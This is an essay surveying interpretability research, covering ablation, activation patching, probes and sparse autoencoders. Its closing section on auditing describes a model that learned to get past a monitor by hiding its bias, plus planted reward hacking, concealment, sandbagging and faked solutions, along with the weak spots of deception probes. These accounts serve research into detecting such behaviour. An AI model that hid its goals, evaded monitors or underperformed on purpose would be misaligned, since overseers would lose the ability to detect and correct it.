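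It is unclear how far the straight line extends. It bends beyond a dose of −1, and the researchers tested only parts whose weights already pointed to words for truth or falsity, so the share that opposes the signal may differ elsewhere. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) examines larger removals. When ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair came from heads and layers other than the known suppressing ones. When twenty or more were removed, those other heads and layers contributed at least twice as much as reduced suppression did. The paper also found compensation in another model when some heads were left running but their weights were stored in only 4 bits each. Self-repair is therefore not just a reaction to deletion, though Rushing and Nanda had suspected that deletion might explain many cases.

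### Patching a route the model doesn't use

Activation patching is less artificial than deletion because it inserts values from a real input. Researchers often patch only the part of a layer's activations that lies along one chosen direction, hoping to transfer one piece of information and leave the rest alone. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that this can activate a normally dormant pathway and so give a false picture of how the model works.

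A layer with two activations $(u, d)$ is enough to show how. Let $u$ be 1 on prompts about Paris and −1 on prompts about Rome, and suppose that no later layer uses $u$. A later layer does use $d$, and a positive $d$ pushes the answer towards Paris, but $d$ is 0 on every ordinary input. The model gets its answer by some other route. Now patch from the Paris prompt into the Rome prompt along the direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$:

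$$h' = h_{\text{Rome}} + \big[v\cdot(h_{\text{Paris}} - h_{\text{Rome}})\big]\,v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The patch raises $d$ to 1, so the answer moves towards Paris. The direction distinguishes the two kinds of prompt and changes the answer in the expected way, yet the model never uses it. Copying both activations gives $(1, 0)$, which changes nothing. An effect from patching part of a layer is suspicious if patching the whole layer has none.

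Some methods search automatically for a direction that gives the desired result when patched, and they could easily find one like $v$. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues defended such a method in a 2024 reply. One of their arguments, according to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), is that the explanations the method finds still let people predict and control the model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute goes away once each side states what it wants an explanation for.

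That seems right for an engineer who wants to change a model's answers, but it doesn't help an auditor much. In the example, the patch shows that $d$ can change the answer, not that it ever does. Likewise, a direction that makes a model lie when added may not be active when the model lies unprompted. Ölveczky similarly told Scientific American that stimulating neurons with light may show that a circuit can perform a function without showing that it normally does.

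Later work hasn't removed the risk, which is one reason Lin and Liu want researchers to state their assumptions. Ahmad and colleagues rely on their straight line only between two values the neuron actually takes, which helps. But each neuron can have an ordinary value even when no input would produce that combination of values.

### What complete access provides

AI researchers have several advantages that neuroscientists lack:

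| | In a brain | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | A sample of neurons, or changes in blood oxygen | Every activation, exactly |
| Wiring | Nearly complete for a worm, and even then without much of the chemical signalling | Every weight |
| Changes | Hard to confine, and slow or impossible to undo | Exact, reversible and repeatable on the same input |
| Known answers | Very few | Researchers can plant a behaviour and then look for it |

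Researchers can record every common driver inside the model, so none has to stay hidden as $Z$ does in the first toy network. An edit can't leak into neighboring components the way a drug can leak into nearby tissue. Researchers can also hold all the later components at their original values, which nobody can do with the rest of a finch's brain while silencing Nif. They can then release the components one at a time to measure how much each contributes to the repair. Rushing and Nanda isolated the effect of rescaling this way.

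So complete access makes compensation much easier to measure, but researchers still have to work out which parts to group together and what they compute. People with all four advantages have failed to do this.

### A microprocessor with every transistor in view

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip under a microscope and built a simulation of all its 3,510 transistors, accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

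"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" removed one transistor at a time from a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors (45%) made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 (44%) stopped all three games. Removing any of the other 385 stopped one or two games. Some of these were needed only for *Donkey Kong*, so a neuroscientist might have called them *Donkey Kong* transistors.

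Concluding that a transistor is specific to one game would be badly wrong, because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, that any program can use. One game may need a certain operation to start up when another doesn't. The lesions were perfect by the standards of biology, since each hit exactly one part, the chip could not adapt, and the result was certain. Each lesion correctly established that the transistor was necessary for the game, but revealed almost nothing about what the transistor does.

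The observational methods did no better. A few transistors switched on and off at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording plotted directly helped set it. Granger causality correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, influence the accumulator, which holds results. But it also indicated communication between two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently, and in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. A method that reduces all the activity to a few patterns did pick out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

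None of this revealed how the chip works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, performs an operation on the numbers in its registers, stores the result and repeats. Electrical engineering undergraduates learn this, and the chip makes sense at this level of description. More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped, since the researchers already had the state of every transistor at every moment.

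The test was somewhat unfair. The researchers admit that they used the methods naively, and they applied them only while the games were starting. They think the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. Removing whole modules might also have shown a rough division of labour. Brains also differ from processors, so the methods' failure on the chip doesn't prove that they fail on brains. Still, the researchers note that the right structure would be fairly easy to test for anyone who could guess it, and the standard methods didn't provide that guess.

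### Many explanations that pass the same test

Even when a good guess passes its test, other guesses might pass it too. Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could check nearly every possible explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

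They first looked for circuits by taking each possible sub-network, deleting everything else, and checking whether it still computed XOR. They found 85 that did so perfectly. Then they tried to label the neurons in each one as logic gates. A neuron whose activation is 0, 1 or 2 when neither, one or both inputs are on could stand for "or" or for "and", depending on the cut-off. The labels of later neurons have to fit with the earlier ones, which rules out many combinations, but each circuit still had about 536 consistent labellings on average. In total, there were 45,543 explanations of a network small enough to draw by hand.

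They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that might carry it out. They tested each possible explanation with a form of patching. They replaced the value of one step of the algorithm, such as "A or B", with its value on a different input, made the corresponding replacement in the neurons, and checked that the algorithm and the network gave the same output. An explanation passes perfectly if the outputs agree for every replacement. The team tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways of matching them to the neurons that passed perfectly, with some for each algorithm.

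As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Most of these counts are too low because the team had to skip the larger circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between algorithm and neurons, and none had exactly one explanation in the first search. In a bigger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers had 3,209 valid circuits.

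These totals make the disagreement look worse than it is. Some of the circuits probably differ only by a connection that has no effect. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. But both explanations can be true, because a network can contain two working copies of the algorithm, just as either half of a mouse's premotor cortex can hold the plan. Two different algorithms can also pass the same interventions perfectly, which is more troubling.

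Language models may be less ambiguous because they do many things at once. When the team trained one small network on several logic gates, the number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to about four, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Hu and colleagues also cite work in which a model's algorithm stayed fairly constant over training while the components that carried it out changed, so a description of the algorithm may be more stable than a list of components. Still, nobody can search a large model exhaustively, and Méloux and colleagues reasonably put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the problem disappears with size.

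### Checks that would have caught these errors

Researchers discovered most of these mistakes when they tried a second kind of intervention. With muscimol alone, for example, the rats' skill would have seemed to be stored in the motor cortex. In a language model, a second intervention is easy to run. Researchers can remove a part alone and together with its suspected backups. They can also replace its output with zero, an average or its value on another input, or change the output gradually. Rushing and Nanda advise against using zero in particular, because it changes the size of the running total the most, and suggest holding the rescaling fixed during the test.

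Agreement between interventions is reassuring only if they could have disagreed. Patching along $v$ would move the answer towards Paris at both half and full strength, and both results would be misleading. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers first state what operation they think a part performs. They can then work out where and when an intervention should have an effect, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same. In the Paris example, someone who thought the model really used $v$ would have predicted that copying the whole layer would change the answer, and a quick test would have shown that it didn't. Ahmad and colleagues similarly fixed their line before running the in-between doses, though they point out that another smooth curve might have fitted as well.

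Researchers can also test a method on a system whose workings they already know. Jonas and Kording recommend simulated processors, and researchers could use small networks like those of Méloux and colleagues to measure how many wrong explanations a stricter test rules out. Gong and colleagues followed good practice by using the eight known backups only to score their method. For hidden goals, the nearest equivalent is an audit of a model with a planted behaviour. But much of the work on self-repair, including Gong's and part of Ahmad's, uses the same GPT-2 circuit for the same kind of sentence, so a method that does well there may have been shaped over several years to fit that circuit.

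## Do readings of a language model predict the effect of changing it?

Some readings of a language model predict the effect of changing it. The model's ability to handle language depends heavily on the units that respond more to sentences than to nonsense, and a brief test of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature predicts fairly well whether the feature can steer the model. But a probe's accuracy, a readable pattern in the activations and the texts that activate a feature are all poor predictors of what a change will do. Neuroscientists found the same problem in the monkey area LIP, where neurons closely tracked a decision but had little effect on it. Leaking drugs and scanner noise can't explain the mismatch in a language model.

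### What a probe finds and what a model uses

Language researchers knew about this gap by 2021, as two papers cited by Hu and colleagues show. Ravichander and colleagues (2021) found that models encode linguistic properties even when the task they were trained on doesn't need them. Elazar and colleagues (2021) used "amnesic probing", which removes a property from the activations and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. They found that a probe's accuracy didn't reliably track how much the model depended on the property. In image networks, too, a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of its importance for the task, although changing some interpretable units did alter the network's behaviour.

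A probe's weights depend only on the activations and the labels, so two models with identical activations at one layer but different later layers would give the same probe, even if only one of them used the information. A probe alone therefore can't show whether a model uses the information, and this is also true of probes for deception.

### The salmon and the random network

A probe's finding may have nothing to do with the model's training, and this can be checked before asking whether the model uses what the probe found. Luck can easily produce a finding, as it did when a dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs in a brain scan. If a scan has 50,000 voxels and each has a 0.1% chance of passing the test by luck, about 50 will pass even when the brain isn't responding. Dividing the usual 5% threshold by the number of voxels, so that each has to pass at one in a million, removes nearly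 all of these false positives.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a stricter threshold isn't enough for language models. It would remove the weak correlations between single activations and the labels in a random network, but a probe on the same network can still beat guessing by a wide margin. The paper therefore compares the network with randomised copies of it, much as Cui and colleagues compared real brain lesions with displaced ones.

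The paper tests this on BERT with 1,000 film reviews and 100 copies of the network with random weights. A layer fails at the 5% level if probes on five or more of the copies do at least as well as the probe on the trained network. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but the test could not distinguish any of them from probes on the random copies. For parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), only the middle layers passed.

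BERT may still encode sentiment and grammar despite these failures. For sentiment, its advantage over random copies grew in the later layers, and the input to the first layer already contains much of the information about parts of speech. Comparing BERT with random copies shows how little of a probe's accuracy we can credit to training. Scrambling one block of layers tests whether that block contributes anything, and probing a half-trained copy shows when the information appeared. But a probe could pass all these tests and still be reading information the model never uses.

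### Hidden thoughts that look like reasoning

Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026) combined matched controls with interventions in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, a study of latent reasoning models. These models feed their own activations back in as input for several steps before they answer, instead of writing out their reasoning. People can't read these activations, or "latent thoughts", directly, so researchers decode them.

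The decoded thoughts had looked a lot like reasoning. On puzzles that require following links through a graph, the model Coconut seemed to evaluate several paths at once and then select the right one. On arithmetic problems, the decoded thoughts of another model, CODI, often matched the correct intermediate results.

Aswal and colleagues trained both kinds of model from GPT-2 small and reproduced these patterns. They also trained a control on Coconut's schedule, with fixed, learned tokens in place of the fed-back thoughts. The control showed the same apparent search on the graph puzzles. On arithmetic, its activations matched the intermediate results more often than CODI's did. The patterns therefore can't be evidence that the feedback produces them.

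Then they removed the thoughts and measured accuracy again:

| Model | Graph puzzles | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed training schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control with fixed tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut's apparent search through the graph made almost no difference to its answers. On arithmetic, CODI's thoughts were easier to decode, but Coconut depended more on its thoughts, losing 78% of its accuracy without them, compared with 39% for CODI. The mixed-schedule version of Coconut, however, did better at arithmetic without its thoughts.

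Removal can understate a part's role if the rest of the model compensates, so the team also copied thoughts from the model's run on one problem into its run on another. On the graph puzzles, this did nothing to restore the first problem's answer. On arithmetic, copying all the thoughts restored that answer better than copying the activations for the question, in both Coconut and CODI. These results agree well with those from removal.

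A third intervention is harder to interpret. Aswal and colleagues found the directions within each thought to which the model's error was most sensitive, and multiplied the thought's component along them by up to 100. On the graph puzzles, this changed Coconut's answers more often than scaling random directions did, although deleting the same component had preserved accuracy. They conclude that thoughts have a graded influence and that the model doesn't simply bypass them. I think this is weak evidence about ordinary use, because no real input makes the component 100 times larger. Like patching, scaling it that far may activate a route the model doesn't normally use.

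These models are small and take only six latent steps, and larger ones may rely more on their thoughts. In a repeat with a Llama model of about a billion parameters, removing the thoughts again left Coconut's graph accuracy unchanged (99.6%) and cut its arithmetic accuracy from 33.2% to 12.1%. Aswal and colleagues also cite a 2026 analysis by Bhatia, Blank and Nanda of a newer method for reading activations as words. The words suggested a strategy, but changing the activations along the same directions didn't confirm it.

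### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

An engineer who wants to correct a false belief in a model would naturally look for where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this helps. They located facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the words "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then copy the original activations back in at a few neighbouring layers and compute how much of the probability returns:

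$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

A layer with a high score should be where the fact is stored. They edited facts with ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They applied it to 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, at nine different layers.

At the layer where people usually apply ROME, facts with a higher tracing effect were slightly *harder* to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

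Much of the 94.7% of variance probably comes from the gap between the last layer, where edits did badly, and the other layers tested, where the average score was always above 96%. That left little other variation in the scores for tracing to explain. Still, an engineer choosing a layer to edit would have gained nothing from tracing the fact first.

Tracing is itself an intervention, so here one intervention failed to predict the effect of another. A simplified model may explain why. Suppose that each layer adds something to the score of each possible answer, and that layer 17 adds 3 to the score for Seattle. An edit that adds 5 to the score for Paris will change the answer whether it is made at layer 17 or layer 6, so the edit doesn't have to be made where the original answer came from.

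Hase and colleagues looked for a stronger connection between tracing results and editing success by changing the editing task. They erased facts, amplified them, and trained the model to give the right answer despite the noise. Tracing predicted success best in the last task, which is the most like tracing, but even there it explained only a small share of the variance, and always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

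They also point out that researchers often confirm a location by editing the model there and watching its behaviour change. That doesn't show that the same edit would have failed elsewhere.

### Borrowing a brain scan's method

Removing a part of a model is a fairer test of a map of its functions than overwriting that part, because removal should do the most damage where the model carries out the function. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave language models the test that neuroscientists use to find a person's language areas. The person or model reads sentences and strings of made-up words, and researchers look for the parts that respond more to the sentences. The team used 240 of each for the models, ranked each model's units (single activations at the output of a layer) by a *t*-statistic for the difference in response, and set the top ones to zero.

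In ten models, removing a selected 0.125% of the units lowered scores on three language benchmarks by 0.8 standard deviations, while removing the same number of random units lowered them by 0.1. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.125% is about 164 of 131,072 units. In another test, five models had to continue "The quick brown fox". With the top 1% of units removed, all five wrote nonsense, and Mistral mostly repeated the word "fool". With a random 1% removed, four finished the sentence correctly, and the fifth had the fox jump over a lazy lamb instead of a lazy dog.

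This result is the clearest success for an observational reading of a language model. It shows that these units matter, but not that they are specific to language. They responded less to arithmetic and computer code than to sentences, but a model without them couldn't understand any question put to it in words, so the researchers couldn't show that its other abilities had survived. Neuroscientists can show that other abilities survive the loss of language, because some people with severe aphasia still do arithmetic. The random units used for comparison were also not matched for activation size, and units with unusually large activations might both pass the sentence test more easily and do more damage when set to zero.

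In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 67 points of English grammar in seven models. They compared grammatical sentences with ungrammatical versions, such as ones where the verb doesn't agree with its subject. They used half the sentences to identify the top 1% of units and the other half to test the effect of removing them. Accuracy fell by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units. The drop ranged from 0.76 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.91 in a Gemma model, with a median of 5.28.

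The selected units were also consistent. Depending on the point of grammar, between 63% and 95% of the units selected using one half of the data were also selected using the other half, compared with 1% expected by chance. Yet the points of grammar with the most consistent units weren't the ones where removal did the most damage, so finding the same units reliably doesn't show how much they matter.

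Another reading of grammar was a good predictor of the effect of changing the model. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that removing a Llama model's key neurons for verbs changed 46.3% of verb tags, while removing random neurons changed 4.5%. For nouns, the figures were 22.3% and 4.9%.

The results were much weaker for social reasoning and mathematics. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units that respond more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs, and for units that respond more to hard sums than to easy ones. Removing the false-belief units did specific damage in only four of ten models, and removing the hard-sum units did so in only three.

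Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, then tried 11 language models and five that also handle images, with up to 90 billion parameters. Removing the top 1% was no more damaging than removing random units on any of the six benchmarks. On tests of social reasoning, removing the units chosen for mathematics did more harm than removing the units chosen for social reasoning. And on one mathematics test, the *least* active units were the most damaging to remove. (If "least active" includes units with large negative activations, some of them may not have been idle at all.)

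The abilities may simply be more spread out than grammar, but I suspect that part of the problem is the number of examples. The belief test uses only ten stories of each kind. For two groups of $n$ examples whose means differ by $d$ standard deviations, the expected *t*-statistic is about

$$t \approx d\sqrt{n/2}$$

A unit with a real difference of half a standard deviation would have an average t-value of 5.5 with 240 sentences of each kind, but only 1.1 with ten stories. If no unit distinguished the stories, the top 1% would still have t-values above about 2.6 by chance. So the top 1% from ten stories could be mostly noise, like the voxels in the salmon. Jamaa and colleagues also recommend a larger and more varied set of stories.

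### Features that respond and features that act

SAEs need no labels, so researchers don't have to choose a contrast. Each SAE feature reads the activations through one list of weights, $w$, and writes to them through another, $d$. The texts that activate the feature depend on $w$, while the effect of steering depends on $d$ and on what the later layers do with it. People usually name a feature after the texts that activate it and expect that turning it up will make the model write about the same thing, but the equations of an SAE don't guarantee this.

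Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separately measured what activates a feature and how the feature affects output in two Gemma models. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that would score highest if the model turned the feature's writing direction $d$ straight into a prediction. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear in this list. To get the output score, they turned the feature up strongly while the model read "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the model became to write a token from the list.

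One feature in an early layer responded strongly to the word "primary" (an input score of 0.82) but had an output score of almost zero. Turning it up moderately did nothing useful, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school". Later layers apparently used the feature as a sign that the latest word was "primary", so they predicted the word that usually follows it. A feature for "hair" in a late layer had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and turning it up made the model write fluent sentences about hair. Most features scored high on only one measure or on neither. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers, and output scores were high in the last third.

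Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 roughly doubled how often the steered text contained the intended words. Part of the gain arose because this filter favours late layers, but it also helped among late layers alone. Features' activations were of little use for finding features that steer well. Arad and colleagues also cite earlier work in which written explanations of features, based on the texts that activate them, had a weak negative correlation with the features' causal role.

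This bears on a dispute about whether SAEs are useful at all. In 2025, Wu and colleagues published AxBench, a benchmark that scores steered text on whether it contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. SAEs did worse than much simpler methods. Arad and colleagues reran the test with their filter:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
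| ReFT-r1, trained with some supervision | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, which is correct relative to AxBench's own figures. Relative to their own rerun, the gain is 1.9 times at layer 20 and 1.2 times at layer 31. AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, so filtering out features that fail also seems to remove their concepts, leaving an easier set than the one used to test the other methods. Prompting the model still scores about twice as high as the best SAE result.

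The output score also relies on intervention, because computing it requires turning the feature up and observing the result. Here a small intervention predicts the effect of a larger one, much as a few doses predicted the effect of complete removal in Ahmad's experiments.

SAEs have also been disappointing as tools for reading models. *The Dead Salmons* cites work in which SAEs produced apparently interpretable features from random networks, and cites Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) for the finding that SAEs often fail to generalise. Google DeepMind had the same problem with its SAE-based probes.

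More recent results are a little more favourable to prediction without intervention. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses an SAE's weights alone, without running the model, to measure how crowded the space around each feature's writing direction is. It then compares this crowding with how hard one has to push the feature to get a fixed effect. The rank correlation reached 0.546 in absolute value in Gemma models, which would correspond to about 30% of the variance in the ranks. In a Llama model it was 0.266, or about 7%. In a Qwen model, crowding predicted whether a feature could steer at all, but not how hard one had to push. Measuring crowding can therefore shorten a search for good features, but one still has to test them. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAE tools for the Qwen models, still selects features to steer by comparing their activations on examples with and without the desired behaviour.

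Activations better predicted the effect of changes in a model that drives a car. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edited road images in ways that should make the car stop, and recorded which SAE features responded. Turning up these features on the original task of planning a path tended to make the car brake, as expected. Only the most responsive features were tested, so it isn't clear how many of the others would also have made it brake. But a driving model has fairly direct links between what it sees and what it should do, whereas a language model often has to recognise one word to write a different one.

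## Auditing AI systems for hidden goals and deception

An auditor may want to claim that an AI model's answer was deceptive, that the model has a particular hidden goal, or that it has no hidden goal. Readings of the model's activations can support the first two claims, mostly by suggesting what to test next. Neither readings nor questioning can yet support the third with much confidence. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models with planted behaviours, and the most successful tools worked by questioning the model from outside. Readings have been most useful for showing that a model's activations represent its situation as a likely test when its output doesn't mention this.

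### What each claim requires

A model that gives a false answer may be lying or simply mistaken. Liars' Bench, a collection of language models' lies that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, counts a statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false. It defines the model's belief as whatever the model consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. An auditor therefore also needs the same model's answers without that pressure. The label can still be wrong. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* shows that some prompts seem to change what a model believes, so an answer that contradicts its other answers may be sincere.

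To establish that a model has a goal, an auditor has to show that the model acts because of what the action will achieve. *Difficulties* gives the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, the second explanation is more likely.

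The same doubt applies to a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained in 2025 to summarise loan applications. They rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to get past the monitor by describing applicants of other nationalities more critically. It might have been concealing its bias on purpose, or it might just have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some people. Researchers could test this by convincing the model that no monitor will read the summary and checking whether the wording changes. That test is an intervention, though reading the model's activations could suggest which explanation to test first.

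The claim that a model has no hidden goal depends on how often the audit would have found one. Let $p$ be the probability of a hidden goal before the audit and $s$ the chance that the audit finds a goal that exists. If the audit never accuses an innocent model, a clean result changes the probability to

$$p' = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

If the probability that a model has a hidden goal is 10% before an audit, a clean result lowers it to about 0.6% when the audit's chance of detecting such a goal, $s$, is 95%, but only to 5.3% when $s$ is 50%. Auditors can estimate $s$ only on goals that someone planted, so nobody knows it for goals that arise by accident in training.

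### Deception probes on unfamiliar lies

Deception probes are usually trained on pairs in which the model makes the same statement under an instruction to be honest and under an instruction to deceive, as in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). Because the statements match, the probe can't rely on their content. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of instruction accounted for 70.6% of the variance in how well such probes performed. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, but the result might also mean that the probes partly detect the instruction.

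Liars' Bench tests probes on other kinds of lies. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers in seven datasets, all written by the four models under test. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on instruction pairs do little better than guessing on most of the datasets at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of answers to ordinary requests.

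In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although it has shown elsewhere that it knows. The benchmark's probe for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model ranked a random lie above a random honest answer only 12% of the time, so it usually ranked the two in the wrong order. A probe trained the same way on the model's middle layer ranked the answers well but flagged none of the lies at the threshold. Gao's probe for AI agents also ranked well but raised no alarms.

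A high score on this dataset can mislead too. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, so flagging every reply that denied knowledge would give a ranking score of 0.916 without using the activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore also scored the detectors on only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." These included 78 lies and 112 honest answers. They compared each detector with 1,000 random directions in the activations, much as other researchers compare trained networks with randomised ones.

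This check exposed a weakness in one promising lie detector, which the team built by asking the models to play honest and deceptive characters and taking the difference between the average activations for the two roles. On three of the four models, it generalized better to new kinds of lies across the whole benchmark than probes trained on a single dataset. But on identically worded replies from Llama and Qwen, it did no better than random directions could.

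The team did somewhat better by measuring knowledge directly. They took 60 questions whose answers the model knew and 60 that nobody could answer, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They inserted the same denial after each question and computed the difference in average activations between the two groups. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest answers on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. This method comes closer to the definition of a lie than most probes do because it compares what the model knows with what it says.

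Al Zami and colleagues also set stricter thresholds, which flagged 1% of each dataset's own honest answers. None of the six detectors they tested this way caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

Specialised probes might do better. In Natarajan's tests, a single general probe improved the chance of ranking a deceptive answer above an honest one by 3.2 percentage points, while matching a probe to each type of deception improved it by 10.8. But the team chose the matches after seeing the results, so the second figure is an upper limit. Their tests on synthetic data suggest that developers could reach it if they knew the type of deception in advance. A company worried about one kind of lie may know the type, but an auditor looking for an unknown goal doesn't. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that none of fabrications, exaggerations or omissions is consistently the easiest to detect,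 and that training on a mixture of them doesn't necessarily help.

Cheating on a task may be easier to detect than lying, because people can often label examples by checking the work. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, built probes that detect the signal as the model works.

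### When deception is rare

Even a much better probe would raise mostly false alarms if deception were rare. Suppose that a probe catches 95% of deceptive outputs, wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and monitors a model that deceives once in 10,000 outputs. A million outputs then include 100 deceptive ones, of which the probe catches 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest outputs. The share of alarms that are right is

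$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0094$$

or about 1%. Half of the alarms would be right only if the false-alarm rate fell below about one in 10,500. Just to confirm such a low rate with 95% confidence, testers would need about 32,000 honest outputs without a single false alarm.

The same probe would be very useful in a test designed to tempt the model to deceive. If one output in ten were deceptive, 91% of the probe's alarms would be right. An alarm is therefore much more likely to be right during such an audit than in everyday use.

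A second check on each flagged output also helps. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its errors independently, 47% of the outputs that both checks flagged would be deceptive, but requiring both flags would miss nearly 10% of the deceptive outputs instead of 5%. Two probes trained on the same data would probably make many of the same errors, so a better second check would use different evidence, such as the model's written reasoning or its answers to further questions.

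### Looking for planted behaviours

Researchers can test an audit by planting a behaviour in a model and not telling the auditors what it is. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a goal of reward hacking, which they also trained the model to conceal. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four auditing teams found the goal. Taylor and colleagues ran another audit of this kind that year, in which questioning the models from outside wasn't enough to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

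The number of successful teams doesn't show which of their tools mattered, and people can't repeat a game once they know the answer. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor, which let them run more than 11,000 audits. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They trained each behaviour in with either example conversations or 40,000 documents describing it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess.

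The agent could always chat with the model, and in most audits it had one extra tool. At the end the agent made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. The table gives the success rate for some of the tools.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
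| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant. In prefilling, the auditor chooses the first words of the model's answer. These methods did no better than chat alone when the auditing agent had no helper model to write many varied prompts, partly because the agent often didn't use them.

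Text completion was especially good at finding behaviours planted with documents, succeeding more than 80% of the time. The model may have been reproducing parts of those documents. If a goal arose by accident, there would be no such documents to reproduce, so the best result in the table could overstate how well this method would work in a real audit.

Tools that read or changed activations helped only with the easiest models. When the team planted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference when the team planted it with conversations instead and kept the weaker training. After the stronger training, the agent did three to four percentage points worse with the tools than with chat alone.

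Sometimes a reading gave the agent the right lead. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 audits with chat alone and in eight of 16 with an SAE, whose features pointed to AI governance. It found this in 15 audits when using prefilling with a helper model. In other audits, the agent had a good lead but didn't follow it up. For the model that faked its solutions, the SAE showed a feature for the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding.

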